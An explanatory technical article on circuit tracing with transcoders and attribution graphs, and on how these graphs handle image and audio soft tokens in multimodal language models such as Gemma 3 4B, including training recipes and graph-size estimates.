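# Circuit tracing across image and audio tokens in multimodal language models

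## What is circuit tracing, and how do images and sound enter a language model?

Circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal steps led a language model to a particular output. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Circuit tracing takes one prompt and one next-token prediction, splits the computation between them into units that a person can label, and graphs how strongly each unit affects the others. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks from the numbers inside them.

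Researchers developed circuit tracing for text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to trace circuits through the layers of a model that are hardest to analyze, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the technique to produce what they call attribution graphs. Many language models now also accept images and audio. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to one of these models, Google's Gemma 3 4B, and describe their framework as the first of its kind.

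### The residual stream, and why neurons are hard to read

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence. The MLP, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it:

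x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream is the running total at a position. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added so far. Tracing relies on this sum because researchers can ask how much each term contributed to it.

Attention is fairly easy to fit into such an account. An attention head computes weights that determine which positions it reads from, then applies a fixed matrix to what it reads. Once the weights are known, the rest is linear. MLPs are harder because their neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also note in *circuit-tracer*, the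 paper behind an open-source tracing library, that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is really firing.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-describes a dense activation vector x in terms of a few active features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept. The SAE is itself a small network:

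z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z holds one activation per feature and is much longer than x, often by a factor of 32 or more. Training penalizes the squared difference between x and SAE(x). It also penalizes the sum of the activations in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sentence about Sally throwing the ball "to me", where an SAE might split the activation on "me" into separate features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

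A transcoder has nearly the same equations and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and tries to predict that MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec, trained so that TC(x) ≈ MLP(x)

Each transcoder feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector (a row of W_enc) determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. When active, the feature adds its decoder vector (a column of W_dec) to the output.

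The change of target matters when tracing how one feature influences another across an MLP. If one SAE feature sits before the MLP and another after it, the earlier feature's influence on the later one runs through all of the MLP's neurons, and its strength depends on the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a "Polish surnames" feature excites the later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same elsewhere. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

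Transcoder features appear to be no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is roughly a tie. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer gap with an automated test, in which a language model uses a written explanation of a feature to pick out the texts that activate it. On a 160-million-parameter model, with 32 features active at a time, transcoders scored 78.7% and SAEs 70.2%. Swapping in the plain transcoder raised the model's loss slightly more than swapping in the SAE (1.23% against 1.10%), but adding a linear bypass brought the transcoder's increase below the SAE's.

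Paulo and colleagues also used TopK transcoders, a variant that recurs in the multimodal work. These need no penalty on z because they keep the k largest activations at each position and set all others to zero. Yang and colleagues use them for Gemma 3.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ sums contributions from every layer up to ℓ:

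ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) z(ℓ′), over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

This gives shorter graphs, since one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates. It also requires more decoder parameters than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers, according to Ameisen and colleagues. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, that would mean about 17 times as many. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated the method on open models, found that cross-layer transcoders were generally better on GPT-2 but that the per-layer kind was "not dramatically worse". Yang and colleagues chose per-layer transcoders.

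### From replacement model to attribution graph

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder produces a replacement model, whose computation runs through readable features. The replacement model only roughly matches the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original gave its top token a probability above 80%.

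For a single prompt, they therefore correct the copy. At each layer and position, they add back the transcoder's error, MLP(x) − TC(x). They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors) at their values from the original run. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because the corrections would produce the same match with a bad transcoder.

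The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model on that prompt. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = f_dec(s)ᵀ J f_enc(t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, f_dec(s) its decoder vector and f_enc(t) the target's encoder vector. The matrix J maps a vector written at the source's layer and position to its contribution at the target's. It sums over all linear routes between the two. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the vector by its frozen attention weight and its fixed matrix. J excludes routes through other MLPs because the graph represents those as paths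 through intermediate features. For a cross-layer feature, the edge weight is the sum of one such term for each layer the feature writes to. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so their vector replaces a_s · f_dec(s). Error nodes have no incoming edges.

Because everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU.

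### An example with numbers

Lindsey and colleagues describe a trace of Gemma 2 2B, a small text model, on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph shows "Texas" features becoming active, then features that promote the answer "Austin", and also shortcuts that go directly from Dallas to Austin.

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, all biases are zero and normalisation changes nothing. The target is a "say Austin" feature at the last token, with encoder vector (2, 1). A "Texas" feature is active on the token "Dallas", with activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 0). One attention head at the last token copies from "Dallas" with a weight of 0.5, so each unit of "Texas" arrives as (0.5, 0). A "capital city" feature at the last token has activation 2 and decoder vector (0.5, −0.2), which arrives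 unchanged.

| Source | Activation | Arrives at the target as | Weight w | Edge A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | (0.5, 0) per unit | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Capital city" feature | 2 | (0.5, −0.2) per unit | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Embedding of "Dallas" | none | (0.2, 0.2) | none | 0.6 |
| Error node | none | (−0.2, 0.2) | none | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | | 5.0 |

We can check the total without the graph. The four contributions add up to a residual stream of (2.5, 0), and its dot product with (2, 1) is 5.0, the target's pre-activation. In a real transcoder, the biases are not zero and add constant terms to the sum. For example, an encoder bias of −1 would lower the pre-activation to 4.0.

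The sum explains the pre-activation rather than the activation because ReLU turns any negative sum into 0. If the sum had been −1, for example, a list of contributions to the resulting 0 would not show what suppressed the feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the pre-activation for this reason. With TopK, a feature's pre-activation must also be among the k largest for the feature to stay active, and the edges into the feature do not record how it compares with the others.

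Based on the table, switching off "Texas" while leaving the other nodes unchanged should reduce the pre-activation from 5.0 to 2.0. In the real model, the rest of the computation isn't held fixed, so attention may also change. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features and observing the output.

Real graphs are far larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Even unpruned graphs are incomplete. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" feeding the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When the group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly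 all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the graph did not show where the refusal came from. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

### How pictures and sound get in

So far, every sequence has started as rows looked up in a table of token embeddings. A photograph has no row in that table, so developers have found several other ways to feed images into a language model.

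The common design connects an encoder, already trained on images or audio, to a language model. The encoder turns the input into vectors, and a small module called a projector maps these into the language model's embedding space. This encoder is a whole network, unrelated to a feature's encoder vector. The projected vectors are called soft tokens because they occupy positions in the sequence as words do but don't correspond to any vocabulary entry. LLaVA, an open vision-language model that many later ones copied, works this way, and so does *PaliGemma* (2024), whose projector is a single linear layer.

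*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, the most important model here, processes images. The model resizes each picture to 896 × 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. SigLIP, an encoder with about 417 million parameters, produces a vector for each patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection converts the resulting 256 vectors to the language model's width, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4B version. Each of these soft tokens corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, but it also carries information from the rest of the picture because of SigLIP's attention. In the graph, an edge from a soft token starts at this projected vector.

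Sound can enter a language model the same way. Qwen2-Audio, Alibaba's audio-language model, places audio-conditioned tokens in the sequence next to the text, and ordinary self-attention processes both (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026, *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*).

Flamingo, an image-and-text model from DeepMind, adds cross-attention layers to the language model that feed information from the image encoder's output to the text positions, instead of placing the image in the token sequence. Glazer and colleagues list this design, often with a learned gate on the added layers, among the common options for audio.

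Another method turns images and speech into discrete tokens, like those used for text. A separately trained tokenizer divides the input into pieces and replaces each with the number of the closest entry in a learned codebook. These numbers are added to the model's vocabulary and given embeddings, so the model can take them as input and generate them as output, just as it does with words. Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, use this method for images, and Meta's SpiritLM uses it for speech.

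### Native, early-fusion and encoder-free

Writers often use "native", "early-fusion" and "encoder-free" interchangeably, but the terms describe different properties. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "native" for models trained from scratch on all modalities at once, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder. From here on, the term is used more loosely for any model trained on several modalities from the start of pretraining, with or without a separate encoder. An "early-fusion" model combines the modalities in one shared network, starting at its first layer. An "encoder-free" model has no separate network that processes the image or recording first.

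Native multimodal models can use either early or late fusion, and Shukor and colleagues trained both kinds. Their early-fusion models take in image patches through one linear layer, while their late-fusion models have a vision encoder trained from scratch with the rest of the model. Across 457 training runs, the two designs improved with computing power at almost the same rate, with early fusion slightly ahead at small model sizes.

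| Model | Trained on all modalities from the start? | One shared network from the first layer? | Separate encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | Partly | No | Yes |
| Native late-fusion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Native early-fusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Image tokenizer |
| SpiritLM | No, began as a text model | Yes | Speech tokenizer |

Gemma 3 gets a "partly" because its language model was trained on images from pre-training onward, but its image encoder was trained beforehand. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the pre-training data mixed images with text, whereas LLaVA's language model was trained on images only later. The 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models share the same encoder, which stayed frozen throughout. Other adapter-based models continue training the encoder together with the language model. *Language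 Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives InternVL3 as an example and contrasts it with Gemma 3, which uses SigLIP unadapted.

Google's next generation, Gemma 4, includes models with and without an image encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares Gemma 4 12B, which takes pixel patches directly, with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, by measuring how much an image helps each model predict the accompanying text. When each model received about 260 image tokens, the one with the encoder gained 0.20 nats more (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information), but the models also differ in size, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap. The difference was much larger in the paper's own 323-million-parameter models, which gained 0.70 nats with a frozen encoder and 0.04 to 0.07 without one. A pretrained encoder therefore appears to do much of the visual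 processing. In Gemma 3, that processing is finished before the first node of the graph, whereas an encoder-free model has to do it inside the layers that transcoders replace.

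## How does an attribution graph represent image and audio tokens?

An attribution graph represents an image as a block of source nodes, one for each soft token. A single photograph has 256 of these nodes. The formula for their outgoing edges is the same as for words, but the nodes have no word labels.

### From the photograph to the first node

Yang and colleagues traced Gemma 3 4B on prompts such as a photograph of Mars followed by "This is the planet". The photograph starts as 4,096 patches. The image encoder, SigLIP, turns each patch into 1,152 numbers with one linear map and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The results then pass through 27 layers, each with attention and an MLP. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the architecture of the 27B model, which has the same encoder as the 4B.

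The projector's code is in vLLM's *gemma3 mm*, part of an open-source library for running language models. Between the averaging and the linear projection, the projector also divides each of the 256 averaged vectors by its root mean square and multiplies every entry by a learned scale.

A start-of-image marker in the prompt shows where the picture goes. According to its documentation, the open-source training library MaxText expands this marker into the marker itself, a run of placeholders and an end-of-image marker, with line breaks on either side. The 256 soft tokens replace the placeholders, and the whole sequence passes through the language model's 34 layers.

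The graph starts at the input to those layers. For the word "planet", the source node is a row of the embedding table. This row is the same in every prompt, so a researcher knows what the node represents before examining any edges. For the picture, each source node is a vector that the encoder and projector computed from this photograph, and it may never occur again. Only its position in the 16 × 16 grid is known in advance. The start and end markers are in the vocabulary, so they have ordinary named nodes.

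Write e_j for the vector of soft token j, and let t be a feature somewhere in the language model. The edge between them is

A(j→t) = e_j · q, with q = J f_enc(t)

Here f_enc(t) is the feature's encoder vector, and J collects the linear paths from the soft token's position to the feature's, so q is the direction at position j that the feature responds to. The edge can be large and positive even when the 2,560 numbers in e_j are unexplained. The transcoder features in the language model's early layers are the first nodes at an image position that a researcher might be able to label.

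The graph leaves out the SigLIP encoder, which has 417 million parameters. If the encoder loses a detail of the photograph, the graph starts from a vector without that detail, and no node marks the loss. Error nodes record only the part of the language model's MLP outputs that the transcoders fail to reproduce.

### Pushing an edge back through the projector

Yang and colleagues stop at the soft token, but the projector is simple enough to follow an edge one step further back. Let v_p be the encoder's output for patch p, and let u_j be the average of the 16 patch vectors that make up soft token j:

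u_j = (1/16) Σ v_p

Let r_j be the root mean square of u_j, G the diagonal matrix of learned scales and W the projection matrix. Then

e_j = W G u_j / r_j

Substituting this into the edge formula gives

A(j→t) = Σ (v_p · q′) / (16 r_j), with q′ = G Wᵀ q

The sum runs over the 16 patches, and q′ is the same target direction expressed in the encoder's 1,152 dimensions. An edge from one soft token therefore splits into 16 edges, one from each patch vector.

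A sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output would split them again, this time into features with labels. It would write each patch vector as a constant b, plus active features with activations z_i and decoder vectors d_i, plus an error:

v_p = b + Σ z_i d_i + error

Encoder feature i on patch p then contributes

z_i (d_i · q′) / (16 r_j)

to the language-model feature t. The constant and the error contribute in the same way, and all the pieces add up to the original edge. Instead of an edge from grid position 137, a researcher might find that most of the edge came from, say, an encoder feature for craters.

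The normalisation factor r_j depends on the whole of u_j, so the split is exact only if r_j is held at its value from the original run. Circuit tracing already treats the language model's own normalisation this way, but holding r_j fixed can mispredict the effect of removing a feature. Suppose, for illustration, that u_j is (3, 4), where one encoder feature supplies the 3 and another the 4. The root mean square is 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85 after division. If a researcher removes the second feature, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the first entry rises to 1.41. The first feature's contribution has grown by two-thirds, whereas the frozen formula predicts no change. *PaliGemma* avoids this problem because its projector is only a linear layer.

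The split fails in adapter-based models that use a small MLP as the projector. For example, if two encoder features each add 1 to the input of a hidden ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5, either feature alone leaves the neuron at 0, but together they bring it to 0.5. The arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that 0.5 belongs to each feature. A gradient would give an answer that holds only near this input. The alternative is to treat the projector like any other MLP and train a transcoder to replace it.

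### Why a patch vector is not a piece of the picture

Even with a linear projector, the derivation ends at the encoder's output. SigLIP's attention has already mixed information across patches by that point, so v_p does not describe the 14 × 14 pixels at patch p alone. For example, the vector for a patch of sky may also carry information about an aeroplane elsewhere in the image.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows pathways from image patches to the words of a caption and finds that nouns and adjectives that refer to something visible depend on a small subset of image regions. In a model with an encoder, such a result shows which positions the language model used. Mapping those positions onto regions of the image, in this or any other trace, also assumes that the encoder kept each region's information at the corresponding position.

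Yang and colleagues estimate where a soft token's information came from by multiplying attention matrices from the encoder's last layers. They report that the resulting maps sometimes miss the relevant region. The maps also leave out the encoder's MLPs, so they can't show what the encoder computed from that information.

Sparse dictionaries inside the encoder could fill part of the gap. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. At layer 36 of 40, they found 90 features that each covered several image classes and exactly matched a broader category, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. This suggests that encoder vectors break down into recognisable concepts. However, these SAEs were trained on a single summary vector for each image, whereas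 Gemma 3 passes on patch vectors, so a dictionary for Gemma 3 would have to work on those.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* comes closer, with SAEs at a middle layer and at three-quarters depth in Gemma 3's own encoder. Their features still can't be used directly in the formula above, because several encoder layers lie between them and the projector, and the MLPs in those layers make the path nonlinear, as they do in a language model. An SAE on the encoder's final output would connect directly, but it would show only what the encoder produced, not how.

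To show how the encoder produced an image token's embedding, researchers would also need transcoders for the encoder's MLPs. If transcoders replaced all 27 MLPs, and attention and normalisation were frozen, edges could run back to the patch embeddings. Apart from constant terms, these embeddings are a linear function of the pixels, so the edges could in principle end at individual pixel values. With 4,096 patches, 27 layers and 48 active features per patch in each layer, the encoder alone would add about 5.3 million candidate nodes to the graph.

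The three larger Gemma 3 models share an encoder, so researchers would need to train only one set of encoder dictionaries for all three. They would have to train it on Gemma's copy of the encoder rather than the public SigLIP, because Google DeepMind fine-tuned the encoder on data from visual-assistant tasks before freezing it.

### Edges between image tokens

In a text model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Ameisen and colleagues define their graph accordingly, so the edges into a feature come from nodes in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions.

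Gemma 3 keeps that rule for text but drops it among image tokens. vLLM's code starts with the usual causal mask, which determines which positions each token can read from, and then lets every image token read from every other image token. An image token from the top left of the picture can therefore read from one at the bottom right, even though the second comes about 250 positions later in the sequence. Yang and colleagues adapted their graphs to include these edges from later image tokens to earlier ones.

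The graph has no cycles, even when edges run backwards along the sequence, because every edge goes up at least one layer. A transcoder feature in layer 5 writes its output after layer 5's attention has finished, so it can affect only layer 6 and above. For example, if a wheel feature at position 200 in layer 5 feeds a car feature at position 20 in layer 9, the car feature can feed a node at position 200 only in layer 10 or above, and that node is different from the wheel feature. The edges into a feature still add up to its pre-activation.

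A node's position means something different for image tokens than for text tokens. In text, a feature on the third word depends on at most the first three words. In Gemma 3, a feature on any image token may depend on the entire picture, first through SigLIP's attention and then through the language model's bidirectional attention. Its grid position shows where the model stores the information. Yang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP and bidirectional attention both complicate tracing, but they have studied only this model.

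In long prompts, the distance between an image and a question also affects which layers can connect them. Five out of every six layers in Gemma 3 are local, so a token attends back over a window of only 1,024 tokens. The 256 soft tokens of one image fit inside that window, but if a question comes thousands of words after the image, no single local layer can connect the two. An edge from an image node to a feature on the question must then either use one of the 4B model's five global layers or pass through several local layers via the tokens in between. The edge is the sum of all these routes.

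Which image tokens can attend to each other also depends on the software. vLLM's code allows attention between any two image tokens in a prompt, even if they belong to different images. According to a warning in the same code, a newer version of vLLM's engine gives worse results on extra image crops because it uses a "simplified attention pattern". An attribution graph reflects whichever mask the program applied, so researchers need to check the mask before they interpret an edge between two images.

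### The question cannot change the image features

Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention only within an image. If the image comes before the question, its tokens cannot attend to the question in any layer, so the image-token features are identical for "What colour is the left cup?" and "How many cups are there?". Text placed before the image, such as an instruction, can still affect those features.

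In PaliGemma, by contrast, image tokens and the prompt attend to each other without a mask, so image tokens can receive information from the prompt that follows them. A trace could therefore contain image-token features that depend on the question. In a trace of Gemma 3 with the image first, such a feature would indicate a mistake in the mask.

When a model answers two questions about the same picture, its computation differs only at the text positions, so a researcher comparing the two graphs can focus on those positions. The pruned graphs may still show different image nodes, because pruning keeps the nodes that matter for each answer.

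It also exposes a weakness of the method. If an image shows a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right, the features for both colours are present on the image tokens whether the question is "What colour is the left cup?" or "What colour is the right cup?" A natural way for the model to retrieve the correct colour is for the text positions to attend to different image tokens for each question. Because circuit tracing freezes attention weights, the graph for the first question would show "red" arriving from the left cup's position but not why the model read from there, the same gap as in the "Aunt Sally" example. This may happen often with questions about a particular object in a scene, although MLPs at the text positions can do some of the selecting, and transcoders would show that part.

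### How large the graph becomes

Yang and colleagues allow 48 active features per token in each of the model's 34 layers. One soft token therefore adds 34 × 48 = 1,632 candidate feature nodes to the graph, the same as a word, but a typical prompt has many more soft tokens than words.

| Input to Gemma 3 4B | Tokens | Candidate feature nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words of one token each | 10 | 16,320 |
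| One image | 256 | 417,792 |
| One image with two extra crops | 768 | 1,253,376 |

The last row applies when users turn on Pan & Scan, an optional procedure for wide or very detailed images. It cuts the image into crops and encodes each crop as a separate image, alongside the original.

The number of possible edges grows even faster. Any image feature can in principle feed any image feature in a higher layer, which gives about 85 billion pairs for one picture, compared with 71 million for the ten words. Bidirectional attention nearly doubles the count for the picture, because a causal mask would rule out almost half of the pairs. Storing all 85 billion edges at two bytes each, the precision that Yang and colleagues use, would take about 170 gigabytes.

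The software therefore limits the graph before pruning it. It ranks features by estimated influence on the output and keeps at most 7,500. That would be nearly half of the candidates for the ten words but less than 2% of those for an image. A feature excluded at this stage can't appear in the final graph, whatever the later settings. The graph also includes up to 10 possible next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the model's probability.

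Influence has a precise meaning in Ameisen and colleagues' version of the method. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the earlier "say Austin" example, the four edges had absolute values of 3.0, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so the "Texas" feature receives 3.0/5.4, or 56%, of the influence on that node. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's total influence is the sum over all paths to the output. With M as the matrix of these shares, the sum is

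B = M + M² + M³ + …

The series ends because the graph has no cycles. The longest possible path in Gemma 3 4B has 35 edges, going from a source node through one feature in each of the 34 layers to an output token.

Yang and colleagues then add nodes until they account for 80% of the influence, and edges until they account for 98%. The resulting graphs usually contain fewer than 2,000 features. A graph by Ameisen and colleagues for a text prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes at a threshold of 0.8 and 236 at 0.95. The comparison is rough because Ameisen and colleagues used a different model and cross-layer transcoders, which give shorter graphs.

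Repetition probably explains part of the difference. A feature for fur may be active on 60 soft tokens of an otter photograph, and each occurrence is a separate node. If influence is spread evenly over the 60, a threshold of 0.8 keeps 48 of them. Yang and colleagues also often see many near-duplicate visual features in one graph, which they attribute to using per-layer transcoders. They group features with similar functions by hand, and the edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members.

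Computing one graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Labelling the graph's features takes far longer.

### Audio tokens, codebook tokens and raw patches

The same formula, A = e_j · q, applies to audio soft tokens, where e_j is the projected vector for a stretch of sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models with frozen vision and audio encoders, and a graph of such a model's language layers would begin after the audio encoder, just as it would after the vision encoder. If the audio projector is linear, the derivation above also applies to it, with time steps in place of patches.

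Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention only for images, according to Ji, and a model that treats audio tokens like text would apply a causal mask to them. Edges between audio tokens would then go only from earlier tokens to later ones. But if the encoder's attention could see the whole recording, a soft token for the first second may contain information about the tenth. A trace could therefore appear to show the model recognising a word before the speaker has said it. The size of the graph also depends on the length of the recording, whereas each Gemma 3 image has a fixed 256 tokens.

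Discrete codebook tokens, as in Chameleon or SpiritLM, behave more like words. Each source node is a row of the embedding table, so a given code always has the same vector, although the code's number has no meaning by itself. A researcher can collect all the pictures or recordings that contain a code. They can also compute how strongly each code excites a first-layer feature at its own position, up to a scaling factor, without running a prompt.

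Each code also has a logit, so a graph can trace why the model generated a particular piece of an image. Soft tokens have no logits, so they can only be sources in the graph.

The drawback is that edges can't go back past the image tokens. The tokenizer picks the closest codebook entry, so most small changes to the picture don't affect which code it picks, but a slightly larger change may switch the code abruptly. No linear formula can divide that choice among pixels or encoder features, so researchers would have to alter the input and see which codes change.

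An encoder-free model such as Gemma 4 12B has neither boundary. If a single linear layer takes in the pixel patches, as in the early-fusion models that Shukor and colleagues trained, an edge from a patch token splits exactly into contributions from individual pixels plus a constant. Such a model may use more tokens, though. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* also tested Gemma 4 12B with a budget of 1,120 image tokens, which would give about 1.8 million candidate nodes per image at Gemma 3 4B's depth and sparsity.

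## How are transcoders trained and their features labelled for image input?

Researchers train a transcoder for image input the same way as for text, except that some positions in the sequence hold soft tokens. They run the model on examples, record the input and output of each MLP, and fit a transcoder to those pairs. Yang and colleagues published one recipe for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, and Damianos and colleagues published another in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*.

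### Two recipes for Gemma 3 4B

| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 81,920, 163,840 or 327,680 | 40,960 |
| Active features per token | 48 | 64 |
| Text data | 144,000 passages of 2,048 tokens | 200 million tokens of written tasks |
| Image data | 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 Cauldron pictures with questions | 300 million tokens from COCO, VQAv2 and CLEVR |
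| Computing time | About 480 H100 hours | About 240 A100 hours |

Both groups train one transcoder per layer. Yang and colleagues tried three transcoder sizes, with expansion factors (the number of features divided by the residual stream's width of 2,560) of 32, 64 and 128. Each training step uses 12 examples, so 30,000 steps cover the 360,000 examples once. The run takes about 60 hours on eight H100s.

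Pictures appear in 60% of those examples, but image tokens fill only about 16% of the positions, not counting captions and questions. The 216,000 pictures supply about 55 million soft tokens, and the text passages supply 295 million tokens. If every position counts equally in the loss, the transcoders are trained mostly on text.

Damianos and colleagues train their transcoders in two stages, first on text alone and then on a balanced mixture of image datasets. COCO provides captions without questions, so they add prompts such as "Describe the image". Training takes about seven hours per layer on one A100. Training on text first could affect what the features represent. The transcoders already have features for words when image training begins, and that training may adapt those features to image tokens instead of finding new ones. If features are later found to be shared between words and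 pictures, this might partly be a result of the training order.

They compared several versions by fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the MLP's output:

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Average FVU |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 64 | 0.048 |
| Transcoder | 64 | 0.049 |
| Transcoder | 128 | 0.049 |
| Transcoder | 32 | 0.051 |
| Transcoder | 256 | 0.054 |
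| Transcoder with L1 penalty | Not fixed | 0.078 |

The L1 penalty, the older method, penalizes the sum of the activations. The SAE has the easier task because it reads the output it has to reproduce, so a gap of 0.001 is a good result for the transcoder. The smallest differences in the table probably mean little. For example, a transcoder with 256 active features could in principle do at least as well as one with 64, so its higher error probably comes from training.

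These numbers are averages over all layers, and the table doesn't separate image tokens from words. The fit on image tokens could therefore be worse than the average of 0.049.

### Does training on pictures improve the fit?

Yang and colleagues compared transcoders trained on their text passages alone with transcoders trained on the full mixture. Training on the mixture gave a lower FVU in every layer, and the gap was widest in the middle layers, around layer 15. They suggest that visual features act as extra constraints that make the model's activations easier to explain, and that the model combines pictures with meaning in the middle layers.

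The comparison can't establish either claim, because each transcoder's FVU is measured on a different kind of data. Adding images changes both the error and the variance it is divided by. In an invented example, MLP outputs on text have a variance of 1 and a transcoder leaves a squared error of 0.2, so its FVU is 0.2. Image tokens have the same variance and error, but their average output is 2 units away from the text average. In an equal mixture of the two, the variance rises to 2, because each type's average is 1 unit from the overall average. The error can stay at 0.2, since a single feature that is active on all image tokens can account for the difference in averages. The FVU then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though neither kind of token has become easier to explain.

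A few extreme tokens left in the data can also inflate the variance, so a transcoder that reproduces them well can get a low FVU while missing much of the rest. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discard every token whose activations are more than 20 times the average size before training or testing. Nearly all of these are the first token of a sequence. They report an FVU of about 0.27 for cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a text model. That is more than five times the figure for Gemma 3, but they allow only about 10 active features per layer, so the higher FVU doesn't show that their transcoders are worse.

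Their results also suggest a simpler reason for the wide gap in the middle layers. Qwen received no images, yet with an equal budget for every layer, FVU rose from 5–12% in the first few of its 36 layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19, then fell below 4% in the last layer. If Gemma's middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct, they have the most room for improvement under any change of data.

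Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their FVU doesn't measure how well a transcoder works on other data. To measure the benefit of training on images, researchers would need to test both sets of transcoders on the same held-out image tokens, and separately on the same held-out text. Both sets should also get the same amount of training, since the full mixture has two and a half times as many examples as the text alone.

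### Dead features and duplicates

A dead feature is one that stays inactive for a long stretch of training. Yang and colleagues find many more dead features in early layers, such as layer 3, than in middle layers. They suggest that the early layers may hold image information in a condensed form that the transcoder fails to separate, or that the dictionary may be much too small for those layers.

The second reason is that a transcoder with too few features to give each concept its own may learn a compact group of features that each cover several concepts, and leave the rest unused. This is counterintuitive because dead features look like spare capacity.

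The training method may also contribute to the share of dead features. Yang and colleagues minimize only reconstruction error, whereas Zhuo and colleagues add a loss term meant to keep features alive. Only about 3% of Zhuo and colleagues' TopK features were dead. With JumpReLU, which activates a feature only above a learned threshold, 41.2% were dead even with a similar term. So image input isn't necessarily the cause of a high share of dead features.

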